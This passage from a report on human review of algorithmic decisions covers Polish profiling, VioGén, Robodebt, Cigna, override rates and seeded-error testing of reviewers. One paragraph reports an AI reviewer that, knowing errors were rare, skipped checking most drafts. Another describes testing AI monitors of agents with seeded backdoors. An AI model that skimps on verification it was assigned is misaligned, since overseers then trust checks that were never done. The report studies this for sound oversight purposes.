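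The counsellor could change the profile, but she had to type a justification, and she saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered all changes. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles. According to AlgorithmWatch, the main reason was that counsellors lacked the time to consider results in detail, and fear of their supervisors was secondary.

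Counsellors certainly had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average profiling interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. Counsellors had to justify overriding the result but not accepting it, so each override put them further behind.

Training materials also allowed counsellors to change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between a job seeker's attitude and answers, which directed their suspicion at the job seeker rather than the formula. Counsellors had no clear standard for calling a profile wrong. Officials had tuned the formula on pilot data to split job seekers into three groups in fixed proportions, initially 20%, 60% and 20%, without testing what help each group needed.

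Many staff were dissatisfied with profiling despite the low override rate. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called it useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Almost half of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, and all of them shaped results through the answers they ticked. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for a homeless person. One described making sure that such a person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. When counsellors picked answers to get a particular profile, they changed the outcome, but the log showed no override.

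The job seeker couldn't correct these answers, because the ministry advised counsellors to conceal the questionnaire. Job seekers had no dedicated way to appeal against the profile either, although some people complained under general administrative law. The system ended after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the government should have specified in a statute which data it used. Poland's Supreme Audit Office had separately found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

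### Spanish police and the VioGén score

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. The result determines how much protection she gets. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) describes a version in which an officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, such as death threats or the use of weapons. The software adds up fixed weights for the indicators present and converts the total into a risk level. In an earlier version, a total above 21.9 meant medium risk and one above 45.3 meant extreme risk. The designers set these cut-offs partly to match the resources available for protection.

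Officers can raise the risk level but cannot lower it. The rule is cautious, since an unnecessary patrol does less harm than a missing one. But each level has compulsory protection measures, so an officer who raises it also gives her colleagues more work. At the extreme level, they must guard the woman around the clock, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. The chief inspector interviewed in the article leads officers who handle about ten reports of gender violence a day.

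The best-known figure about VioGén is that officers keep the assigned level in 95% of cases. People often credit it to the Eticas audit, but Eticas took it from a 2014 study and had no data of its own to check it. The figure also predates the form that Eticas describes, which dates from 2019. Spanish officials still gave a figure of about 95% in 2024, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The remaining 5% can include only cases where the officer thought the level too low, because officers who thought it too high had no way to record their disagreement.

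Eticas concludes that officers are delegating their judgment to the system. It also cites an observation that they relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload. That would be hard to explain by the score's accuracy alone, because a heavier workload doesn't improve it. But Eticas gives no override rates from before and during the pandemic, so the size of the effect is unknown.

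The New York Times looked at a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had scored 55 of the women (56%) as being at negligible or low risk. This is a poor record for a tool meant to direct protection, but it doesn't show that the score is worthless. Women at medium risk or above made up about 13% of active cases at the end of 2021 and 44% of the reviewed killings. The comparison is rough, because the killings and the case counts come from different periods, but it suggests that an officer would be wrong to ignore the score or to treat "low" as safe. The override rate doesn't measure how many of the 55 cases gave an attentive officer grounds to raise the level.

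Spain replaced the system's rules on 30 June 2025. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) abolishes the lowest risk level, whose name implied no appreciable risk although serious attacks sometimes followed. It states that the system does not learn from data or adjust its cut-offs, and that the officer makes the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the result. She can still only raise the level, and only because of signs that the form's indicators do not reflect. She therefore has a clear basis for an override if she learns something the form doesn't cover, but not if she thinks the formula gives too little weight to death threats.

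The new rules also provide for a simple explanation. The report to the court lists every indicator with its answer (yes, no or not known), and officers must tell the woman her risk level and the most important indicators in her case. A reader can spot a wrong answer in the list but can't see how much each answer counted. Officers can repeat the first assessment for up to 72 hours before it becomes final, to reduce the number of unknowns. This gives them time to improve the inputs, the part of the assessment they are best placed to correct.

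### Robodebt and the limits of reviewing single cases

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. The welfare department compared the income that benefit recipients had reported every fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match, it could spread the annual income evenly over the year and treat the difference as undeclared earnings.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in total, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. She now appears to have failed to report earnings while on benefits, and the department demands money back. The calculation is easy to follow, but it is wrong for anyone whose income varied.

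Before Robodebt, officers investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt left recipients to disprove the debts, and from 2016 the department raised many debts without an officer examining them. The department had promised the government large savings. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, and staff who still handled cases had completion targets that they would miss if they stopped to look for old payslips.

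The royal commission that reported on the scheme in July 2023 heard from officers who had warned their managers that averaging produced false debts. These officers could question a single debt but had no authority over the method. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging alone was not lawful. In 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful claims at A$1.76 billion or more, made against about 433,000 people.

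Robodebt differs from the other cases because following the procedure carefully would not have helped. An officer who checked every figure against the tax record would have confirmed the same false debt. No override rate would have revealed the error either, because the error was in the rule the reviewers had to apply.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a system called PxDx that Cigna used to review claims for certain tests and procedures. The software checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna considered the treatment necessary. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a Cigna doctor for denial. The doctors could have opened the patient's file and approved the claim, but former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening the files.

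Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. The doctors may have reviewed a few claims carefully, but they can't have read patients' records as a general practice.

The company called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. It also said the software is simple sorting technology that does not use AI. Denying payment can still leave a patient with the bill. The company did not dispute in its reply that a doctor had to make the decision.

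Patients filed a class action against Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed, including the argument that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would personally decide whether care was necessary. The judge considered only whether the allegations, if true, could support a legal claim, and did not rule on how the doctors had worked.

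Cigna's doctors had a reason for each denial, which was that the diagnosis did not match the procedure. If the software worked as the company describes, this reason also accurately described how the software reached its result. The Polish formula and the Robodebt average were simple too. Replacing a black box with an interpretable model, as Rudin recommends, would therefore not fix a review step in which nobody has time to read the explanation, or in which managers discourage staff from acting on it.

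### How to read an override rate

The override rate counts both the errors that reviewers corrected and the correct outputs that they wrongly changed. In the notation of the previous section, it equals e × h + (1 − e) × f. Very different systems can have the same override rate, as these invented figures for 1,000 cases show.

| | Accurate system, attentive reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
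|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 9 | 5 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 1 | 5 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 2 | 100 |

The first reviewer removes most of the errors, while the second leaves as many as she found. An auditor who sees only the 1% rate cannot tell which reviewer she is auditing. The lending and hiring experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues showed that a high rate isn't proof of good review either.

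The override rate is more useful when combined with an estimate of how often the system is wrong. Reviewers cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they change, so the share of errors they correct can be no higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If the Polish formula put 5% of job seekers in the wrong profile, an override rate of 0.58% means that counsellors corrected at most 12% of these mistakes by changing profiles. To estimate the error rate, an organisation can draw a random sample of accepted outputs and have experienced staff decide those cases again without seeing the original result. Successful appeals are a poorer measure, because many people never appeal. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna expected appeals against only about 5% of denials for one test.

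Logs of the time spent on each case and the files opened can also show that no proper review took place, as in Cigna's case. They can't prove that one did, because a reviewer may leave a file open while she answers email. Logs should also include changes to the inputs, or an auditor will miss the kind of influence that Polish counsellors had through the answers they ticked.

Differences between reviewers are informative if cases are assigned at random. At Sweden's employment service, job seekers choose a time slot and the booking system assigns a caseworker more or less at random. If one caseworker departs from the algorithm's recommendations far more often than a colleague, the difference probably comes from the caseworkers rather than the cases. Comparing what later happened to their job seekers can suggest whose judgment was better.

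A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided unusually direct evidence of whether reviewers notice errors. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline use a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. After the county introduced the tool in 2016, the fault caused errors in some of its inputs, so staff saw wrong scores for some families. In a 2020 study, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared these scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff did not know about the fault but noticed a problem, probably because they had other information about the family. Their override rate alone would not have revealed this. The comparison was possible only because researchers could later calculate the correct scores.

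Recordings of discussions can show even more than logs. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of child welfare workers discussing cases. The workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When such workers agree with a mid-range score, they may have reached the same conclusion without it. An auditor should therefore calculate override rates separately for each score range, because an overall average would mix these cases with those where the score influenced the decision.

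Override rates are harder to define when a language model drafts a letter or a case summary. The reviewer seldom rejects the whole draft. She may correct one false statement and leave another, or change only the tone. Counting edited drafts would give a new comma the same weight as a reversed decision. To measure overrides properly, the organisation would have to keep both the draft and the final version and classify the changes by whether they affected the facts, the reasons or the outcome.

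### Why the reviewer gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to an automated system can be blamed when it fails. She compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Control over such a system is spread among designers, managers and software, but people still look for responsibility in the last person who touched it.

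One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Accounts of it stressed operator error, although an indicator light had misled the operators about a valve that was stuck open. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually in a situation they had rarely practised. In both cases, the operators made mistakes, but the system had made mistakes likely.

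A compliance reviewer is in a similar position, because her signature makes her responsible for a refusal that she had two minutes to consider. The Spanish instruction gives the officer the final decision, even though she cannot lower a level that she considers too high. The EDPS warns that a human in the process should not serve to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) criticises oversight policies partly because they can shift responsibility in this way.

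The prospect of blame also affects how the reviewer makes decisions. If she overrides the system and turns out to be wrong, the log shows that she departed from its advice. If she accepts a wrong output, she can say that she followed the same procedure as everyone else. Agreeing is therefore usually safer for her. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves to have been right. An organisation that asks for written reasons only when reviewers disagree makes this imbalance worse.

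Elish's argument explains a tendency that has exceptions. The royal commission on Robodebt directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials, Cigna is the defendant in the class action, and the Dutch regulator fined Uber rather than its staff. But courts and inquiries usually act years later. Inside an organisation, a manager who has to explain one wrong refusal will find it easier to discipline the loan officer than to question the officer's caseload.

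Organisations also have a financial reason to keep review short. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, observe that US benefits agencies often turn to algorithms for efficiency, and argue that reviewers need time and support to analyse and overturn the results. Longer reviews reduce the efficiency gain. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a year at 30 minutes each, or 5,000 hours in total. If it buys software and budgets for two minutes of review per case, it saves about 4,670 hours. With 15 minutes of review, it saves 2,500. The office may therefore set the review time in its business case for the software, before anyone has tested how long a proper review takes.

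### When the supplier holds the evidence

A reviewer may have the time and authority to investigate but lack the evidence. Suppose the bank in the loan example rents its credit model from another firm. When the refused applicant asks why she was turned down, the bank can see the data it sent, the score it got back and perhaps a few reason codes. To check whether these codes are right, it would need three things that the supplier holds: the exact version of the model that produced her score, the values the model used after any automatic processing, and the reference applicant used in the explanation.

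The law usually requires the bank to answer the applicant's request for an explanation, as the AI Act will. But if the model runs on the supplier's computers, the logs may stay there, and the supplier may delete them after six months, possibly before she complains. By then the supplier may also have replaced the model, and an explanation from the new version would not describe the decision she is contesting.

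In Poland, a ministry acted as the supplier. It controlled the formula, and local job centres had to use the results. The ministry refused to publish the scoring rules, so even a job centre that wanted to explain a profile to someone could not have shown how the points added up. The digital rights group Panoptykon obtained the rules only after going to court.

Outsiders can also fail to get the information they need from either a software company or its client. When Eticas asked the software company SAS about its agreement with Spain's interior ministry to add data analysis to VioGén, SAS declined to disclose anything because the system belonged to the ministry. The ministry never gave Eticas access to the data used to build and validate VioGén. The auditors had to rely on interviews and public records of killings, so they could not tell what an officer had seen on the screen or why she had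 left a risk level unchanged.

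## What must be in place for the review step to work, and how can it be tested?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions: she can change the result, knows enough, can concentrate and wants to find mistakes.

| Condition | What the loan officer needs | How she might lack it |
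|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the refusal | The override button works only after the letter has gone out |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the case, the system and her options to recognise when to act | She sees a score but not the records behind it |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | The queue is so monotonous that anyone's mind would wander |
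| Fitting intentions | The wish to prevent harm, with due regard for everyone affected | Her bonus depends on how many cases she clears |

The authors also use the first three conditions as their test of moral responsibility, so by that test an officer who lacks one of them is not to blame for the errors she lets through. People's sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to the crash than those who had one.

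In its 2025 paper, the EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that the reviewer must be able to override the system when appropriate. The EDPS is mainly concerned with pressure from employers, while Sterz and colleagues also consider tired and distracted reviewers. A bank has to deal with both problems. All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough, so a bank can only find out by testing its reviewers.

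### What should come with an explanation

An explanation can contribute only to epistemic access. Before the bank gives its officers explanations, it should check that they are faithful to the model. It could build a small test model that scores applicants on debt alone and run the explanation program on it. If the program attributes any of the score to income, the method or its settings are wrong. A pass is less conclusive, because the bank's real model is more complex. To test explanations of the real model, the bank can change the factors they name and check whether the score moves as an officer would expect.

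The explanation should also be stable. Günther and colleagues call an applicant's SHAP values locally stable if they stay within a set tolerance for all similar applicants. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes tracking two more measures while a model is in use. One compares explanations of similar decisions over time. The other, Kendall's tau, compares how SHAP and LIME rank the same factors. Tau is the number of pairs of factors that the two methods rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Four factors make six pairs, so if the methods disagree about one pair, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

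A falling tau is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. The two methods can also agree when both are misleading. In Pathak's case study of a fraud detection system, 78% of the decisions without an adequate explanation involved transactions above $10,000, which the average for the whole system did not reveal. A bank should therefore calculate such measures separately for its riskiest decisions.

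Every attribution should come with a statement of its baseline and a statement of what the reader may not conclude from it. The baseline matters because low income can account for 25 points or 40 depending on the reference applicant. Günther and colleagues' explanation cards are the most developed proposal for the second statement. A card gives the limits within which a counterfactual holds for the applicant herself and states which similar applicants would get the same advice. For example, the advice on the card for the German credit model also applies to applicants who are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have savings below 100 Deutschmarks.

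The card for SHAP takes the 50 most similar patients in the data, varies one input, such as age, for each and records how the prediction changes. It plots the largest and smallest changes as two lines around the SHAP values. The farther apart the lines are, the less a doctor can infer from the plot about an older patient.

Once the provider has designed a card, software can fill in the text for each case. But each explanation method and group of readers needs its own design, and the extra calculations cost money. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether cards reduce misreading.

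### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

If the officer sees the score first, she may anchor on it, noticing facts that fit it and overlooking others. To counter this, the bank can have her record her own decision before the system shows its output. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think about a case first partly counters anchoring, although people accept such systems less readily. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI in software security, cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced overreliance.

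The procedure also produces evidence of the system's influence on the officer. If she first chose approval and then switched to refusal after seeing the score, the log records the change. The EDPS recommends the procedure for detecting automation bias in tasks that are not urgent.

The main drawback is time, because the officer has to decide every case as if there were no AI. She will also often disagree with the model. Suppose she is right in 80% of cases on her own, the model is right in 95%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they disagree 230 times, and the model is right in 190 of these. The bank loses the benefit of the more accurate model if she always keeps her first answer, but there is no point in her deciding first if she always defers to the model. When they disagree, she should go back to the records and change the model's decision only if she finds something specific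 that it got wrong or left out.

### Training, time and incentives

The EDPS recommends that training include real examples of the system's mistakes and instructions for handling the common ones. It cites process-control research in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. The effect may fade, so one course is unlikely to be enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also calls for scheduled practice without the system, since reviewers who rarely decide cases themselves lose the skill they need to judge its decisions. This practice takes officers away from their queue. Training is also limited to the failures the bank already knows about.

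The time a reviewer needs depends on the task. The EDPS contrasts checking whether a photograph shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether that person is committing an offence. A bank could measure how long its reviews need by giving experienced officers a set of cases with known errors and recording how long they take to find the errors. It should do this before it decides how much staff time the software will save.

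In one experiment, the share of errors an AI reviewer caught depended on how much it checked. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written financial drafts, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. When it could look up one line of a company's accounts, it caught about a third of the errors. With nine lookups, it caught them all. But when it was free to choose how much to check and knew that only 2% of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing three times out of four. The result is not direct evidence about people, but it suggests that a bank would not solve the problem of inattention merely by replacing its officers with an AI reviewer.

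Incentives affect whether officers use the time they have. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can make a reviewer more careful. The bank can gain this benefit without discouraging overrides by asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases, whether or not the officer agreed with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding should not harm an officer's career, even where staff have throughput targets. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating and satisfying work may also encourage good intentions, though it cannot guarantee them.

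Some conflicts come from the job description. Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfair rankings. These duties conflict if she can correct a ranking only by inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. The employer would do better to have someone else correct the rankings.

### A second reviewer

The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which two people review each critical decision. The second reviewer can check the first one's decision, or both can decide separately without seeing each other's answers. Deciding separately keeps the first reviewer from influencing the second but doubles the work.

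The benefit of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. The table uses the loan officer from the earlier example, who corrects 40% of the model's wrong decisions and wrongly overturns 3% of its right ones. It adds a colleague who is equally skilled and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers. The model makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong.

| Rule | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
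|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn the model | 32 | 56.1 | 74.1 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn it | 8 | 0.9 | 42.9 |

If either reviewer can overturn the model, they catch more of its errors than a single reviewer does, but they also introduce so many new ones that more errors remain in total. Review reduces the total only if both reviewers must agree, and they still miss 42 of the 50 original errors. Requiring agreement can also add little work, because the second reviewer needs to see only the 48 or 49 cases that the first wants to overturn. The bank should mix in some cases that the first reviewer accepted, so that the second can't tell what the first decided.

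Real colleagues share training and habits, so their mistakes overlap and a second opinion helps less than in the table. They may also rely on each other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring process, they found that responsibility could become diffuse between its two official overseers, so each role needs its own written duties.

### Reviewing only a sample

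An organisation that makes thousands of decisions a day may review only some of them. The EDPS notes that reviewers usually examine a sample after the decisions have taken effect, and that this doesn't protect people outside the sample. If a model makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong, a random 10% sample will contain about 50 of the errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of those will correct about 40, leaving about 460 uncorrected. Sampling is therefore better for measuring how often the system fails than for protecting individuals.

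The EDPS wants samples to represent different groups and to include more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An organisation that selects cases by confidence assumes that the system's confidence is low when its output is wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. Some cases should therefore be chosen purely at random, so that reviewers also see mistakes the system made with high confidence.

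Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal way to select cases, called conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it without human input, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, limiting people to the proposed answers made the combined decisions more accurate.

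Systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To meet a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. That is a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases, which a buyer who compared only accuracy would not have expected.

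### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

None of these measures guarantees that reviewers will catch errors. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations should test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to exercise independent judgment, instead of asserting that a human is in the loop. The most direct test is to place errors among real cases and count how many the reviewers find.

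Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Officers who check X-ray images of bags almost never see a real bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives into images of passengers' bags. The officer learns straight away whether she found the threat, which real work seldom tells her. The images also keep her alert and make it possible to measure her hit rate. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

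In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied this system at a European airport where officers had detected 88% of the inserted threats. They asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. The officers considered 34% unrealistic, for example because the threat seemed to pass through another object or because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Of the images with a threat inside a bag, 8% looked unrealistic to them, compared with 65% of those with a threat among loose items in a tray.

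Unrealistic images are generally easier to detect, so the officers would probably find fewer than 88% of real threats. Their scores on inserted threats are still useful for comparing officers, since those who scored higher also did better in a separate certification test.

A bank could plant a file that contains another person's missed payments, or one in which the income doesn't match the payslip. It must intercept the officer's decision on that file before it affects a real customer. The file should also look ordinary, because if every planted file has an unusual reference number, officers may learn to spot the number instead of the error.

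The mix of errors in the test is just as important. Suppose half of the real errors are wrong entries, of which the officer catches 90%, and half are misjudged risks, of which she catches 10%. Her true catch rate is 50%, but a test that uses only wrong entries would put it at 90%. The bank can use past mistakes as test cases, but it only has the ones somebody noticed, which may be easier to catch than the rest. Misjudged risks are the hardest to seed, because the bank doesn't know the true probability that an applicant will default. It can falsify a score and see whether the officer objects, but this measures whether she agrees with the model's original score, which may be wrong.

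Staff at AI developers review the work of AI agents with help from AI monitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes testing this review with seeded errors, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measuring the share that both the monitors and the staff miss. A low share could still hide weak human review. If the monitors catch 90% of the errors and the staff catch only half of the rest, just 5% get through. A company should therefore also report the staff's own catch rate.

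### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose a loan officer catches all n errors in a test. A reviewer with a true catch rate of h would manage this with probability hⁿ. The 95% lower bound on her catch rate is the value of h for which that probability is 5%:

h = 0.05^(1/n)

For 14 errors, the bound is 0.807. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would catch 14 in a row only 4.4% of the time, so 14 catches without a miss are good evidence of a rate above 80%. The table gives the number of seeded errors needed for other targets, and for tests that allow one miss.

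| Catch rate the test should demonstrate | Seeded errors, no misses | Seeded errors, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |

Good reviewers will often fail a short test. An officer who catches 90% of errors has only a 23% chance of finding 14 in a row. If she misses one, the bank should extend the test instead of concluding that she is careless. The bound also applies only to errors like those in the test, so a bank that wants to show she catches at least 80% of each of three kinds of error needs to test her on 14 of each.

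If the bank plants one error in every 100 files and an officer reviews 30 files a day, collecting fourteen cases takes about 47 working days. Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but officers who see more errors may look harder for them. If the bank stops planting errors after the test, the officers' catch rate may fall below the measured rate.

The bank must also test for false overrides, where an officer overturns a correct decision, because an officer who overturned every decision would catch all 14 errors. Gaube and colleagues compare monitoring to detecting a signal, with reviewers gathering evidence until they have enough to step in. An officer who steps in on weaker evidence will catch more errors but also overturn more correct decisions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends pairing cases that contain seeded flaws with similar cases that have none.

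If an officer leaves all m correct decisions unchanged, the 95% upper bound on her false override rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/m). If the model is wrong 5% of the time and she catches 80% of its errors, her review reduces errors as long as she overturns fewer than about 4.2% of correct decisions. The bank can show this by testing her on 70 correct decisions, provided she overturns none of them. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit drops to 0.8% and the test needs 370 correct decisions. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the bank can be only 90% confident that both hold. Experienced staff must also have already settled the correct outcome of every test case, which makes the larger test expensive.

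### What the record must contain

Test results describe a reviewer's general performance, but an applicant or a court may ask whether anyone could have changed a particular decision. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that an ordinary log is not enough to establish this, because it records only that an action occurred, when it occurred and whether the system permitted it. The log must also show that someone had the authority to intervene at that moment and enough time to do so before the decision took effect.

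Suppose a log records that a bank issued a refusal at 14:02:10 and that an officer approved it at 14:02:40. If the letter went out at 14:02:15, her approval came too late to matter. If the bank held the letter until the evening, she had hours to stop it. Both cases produce the same two timestamps, so a tamper-proof log would prove that the timestamps are genuine but not which case occurred.

Janssen also requires records to classify events in terms that match the legal question. An entry that reads "approved" is ambiguous, because the officer may have made the decision or only acknowledged that she had seen it. A usable record of a loan review would therefore contain:

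- the data, score and explanation that the officer saw, with the version of the model and the baseline;
- the files she opened, and when;
- her own judgment before she saw the score, if the procedure asks for one;
- her permission to reverse the decision at that time;
- the time at which the refusal would take effect, and the time of her decision;
- the outcome and her reasons for it.

If decisions take effect unless someone intervenes, the bank should also measure how quickly people respond. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides response time into the time from the AI's action to a warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. A bank can rehearse the last step by asking officers to reverse a test decision in the live system, which would show whether the override button works.

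Janssen presents these contents as necessary but not sufficient. Someone can falsify a complete record, and a reviewer with authority and plenty of time may still not think about the case. Janssen has designed an experiment, but not yet run it, in which three groups of experts would try to answer the same questions. One group would use a plain log, another a log that links related events, and the third a log that also classifies the events in legal terms.

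Detailed records also burden the officers, as the Polish job centres showed. An employer that uses review logs to discipline individual officers may discourage the overrides it wants to document. It could let only the auditors see the logs, and judge officers by their results on seeded and correct cases instead of by how often they disagree with the system.

### Can an organisation afford all this?

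The main objection to these requirements is that an organisation meeting them all might as well decide without AI. Some procedures do take more staff time than deciding without it. The office in the earlier example needs 5,000 hours a year to decide 10,000 cases by hand, at 30 minutes each. If its staff first judge every case themselves and then spend five minutes comparing their answer with the AI's, they need about 5,830 hours, not counting training, testing or second reviews.

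That may still be worthwhile where a mistake could cause serious and lasting harm, as in a cancer diagnosis or an assessment of domestic violence. In such cases the AI serves as a second opinion, and the organisation should adopt it only if tests show that people decide better with it. If the organisation cannot pay for proper review, it can leave the decision to people or not use the system for that purpose. The EDPS insists that human oversight cannot make up for a system that is unreliable or violates fundamental rights.

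For a decision of moderate risk, such as an ordinary loan, the office can concentrate its effort on refusals. Suppose the model refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants. Officers spend ten minutes on each refusal, comparing the entries with the applicant's documents and considering anything the applicant has added (500 hours). They judge a random 10% of the refusals in full before seeing the score (150 hours) and do the same for 200 approvals (100 hours). Five officers each review 84 test cases, 14 with errors and 70 without (70 hours). The total is 820 hours, about a sixth of the time needed to decide every application by hand.

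The saving comes mostly from not reassessing the model's risk estimate in every case. Instead, the bank looks for misjudged risks by validating the model and studying the random samples. European data protection law may require more than a check of the entries before a refusal counts as a human decision.

When a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, such as sending a customer's enquiry to the wrong department, nobody needs to approve each decision. It is enough to review a random sample and have a quick way to correct mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes reversibility as the most important criterion for how much a machine may do alone. It also argues that people who must approve large numbers of actions become complacent and catch fewer errors than they would by auditing a sample.

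Organisations have an interest in rating their own decisions as low-risk. A supervisor could therefore require them to justify the rating with evidence, such as how many people complained, how long corrections took and how the mistakes harmed the people affected. If an applicant who was wrongly refused a loan typically waits three months for a correction and loses the house she wanted to buy, the bank cannot credibly call its refusals easy to undo.

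## Which proposals would rely less on reviewing single decisions?

A bank that tests its officers still depends on them to notice wrong refusals. Some reformers would focus mainly on whether an organisation should use the system at all, whether anyone can understand the model, how often its decisions are wrong, and who is liable when review is only a formality. Most would keep some review of single decisions but expect less of it.

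### Proof and public approval before adoption

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were guidance, and ten concerned risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

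Green first finds that people cannot do what these documents ask of them. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Giving reviewers discretion to overrule the algorithm often fails too. London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. US judges often override risk-score recommendations to release defendants, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The usual way to make review meaningful is to help reviewers understand the algorithm, but Green cites an experiment in which people were worse at correcting a model's errors when the model was transparent.

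Green's second finding is that requiring human review makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentences, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor work by the investigators, although by his own account the software was wrong 96% of the time. This drew attention away from the people who had chosen the software.

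Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. He would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy tests show the algorithm to be.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
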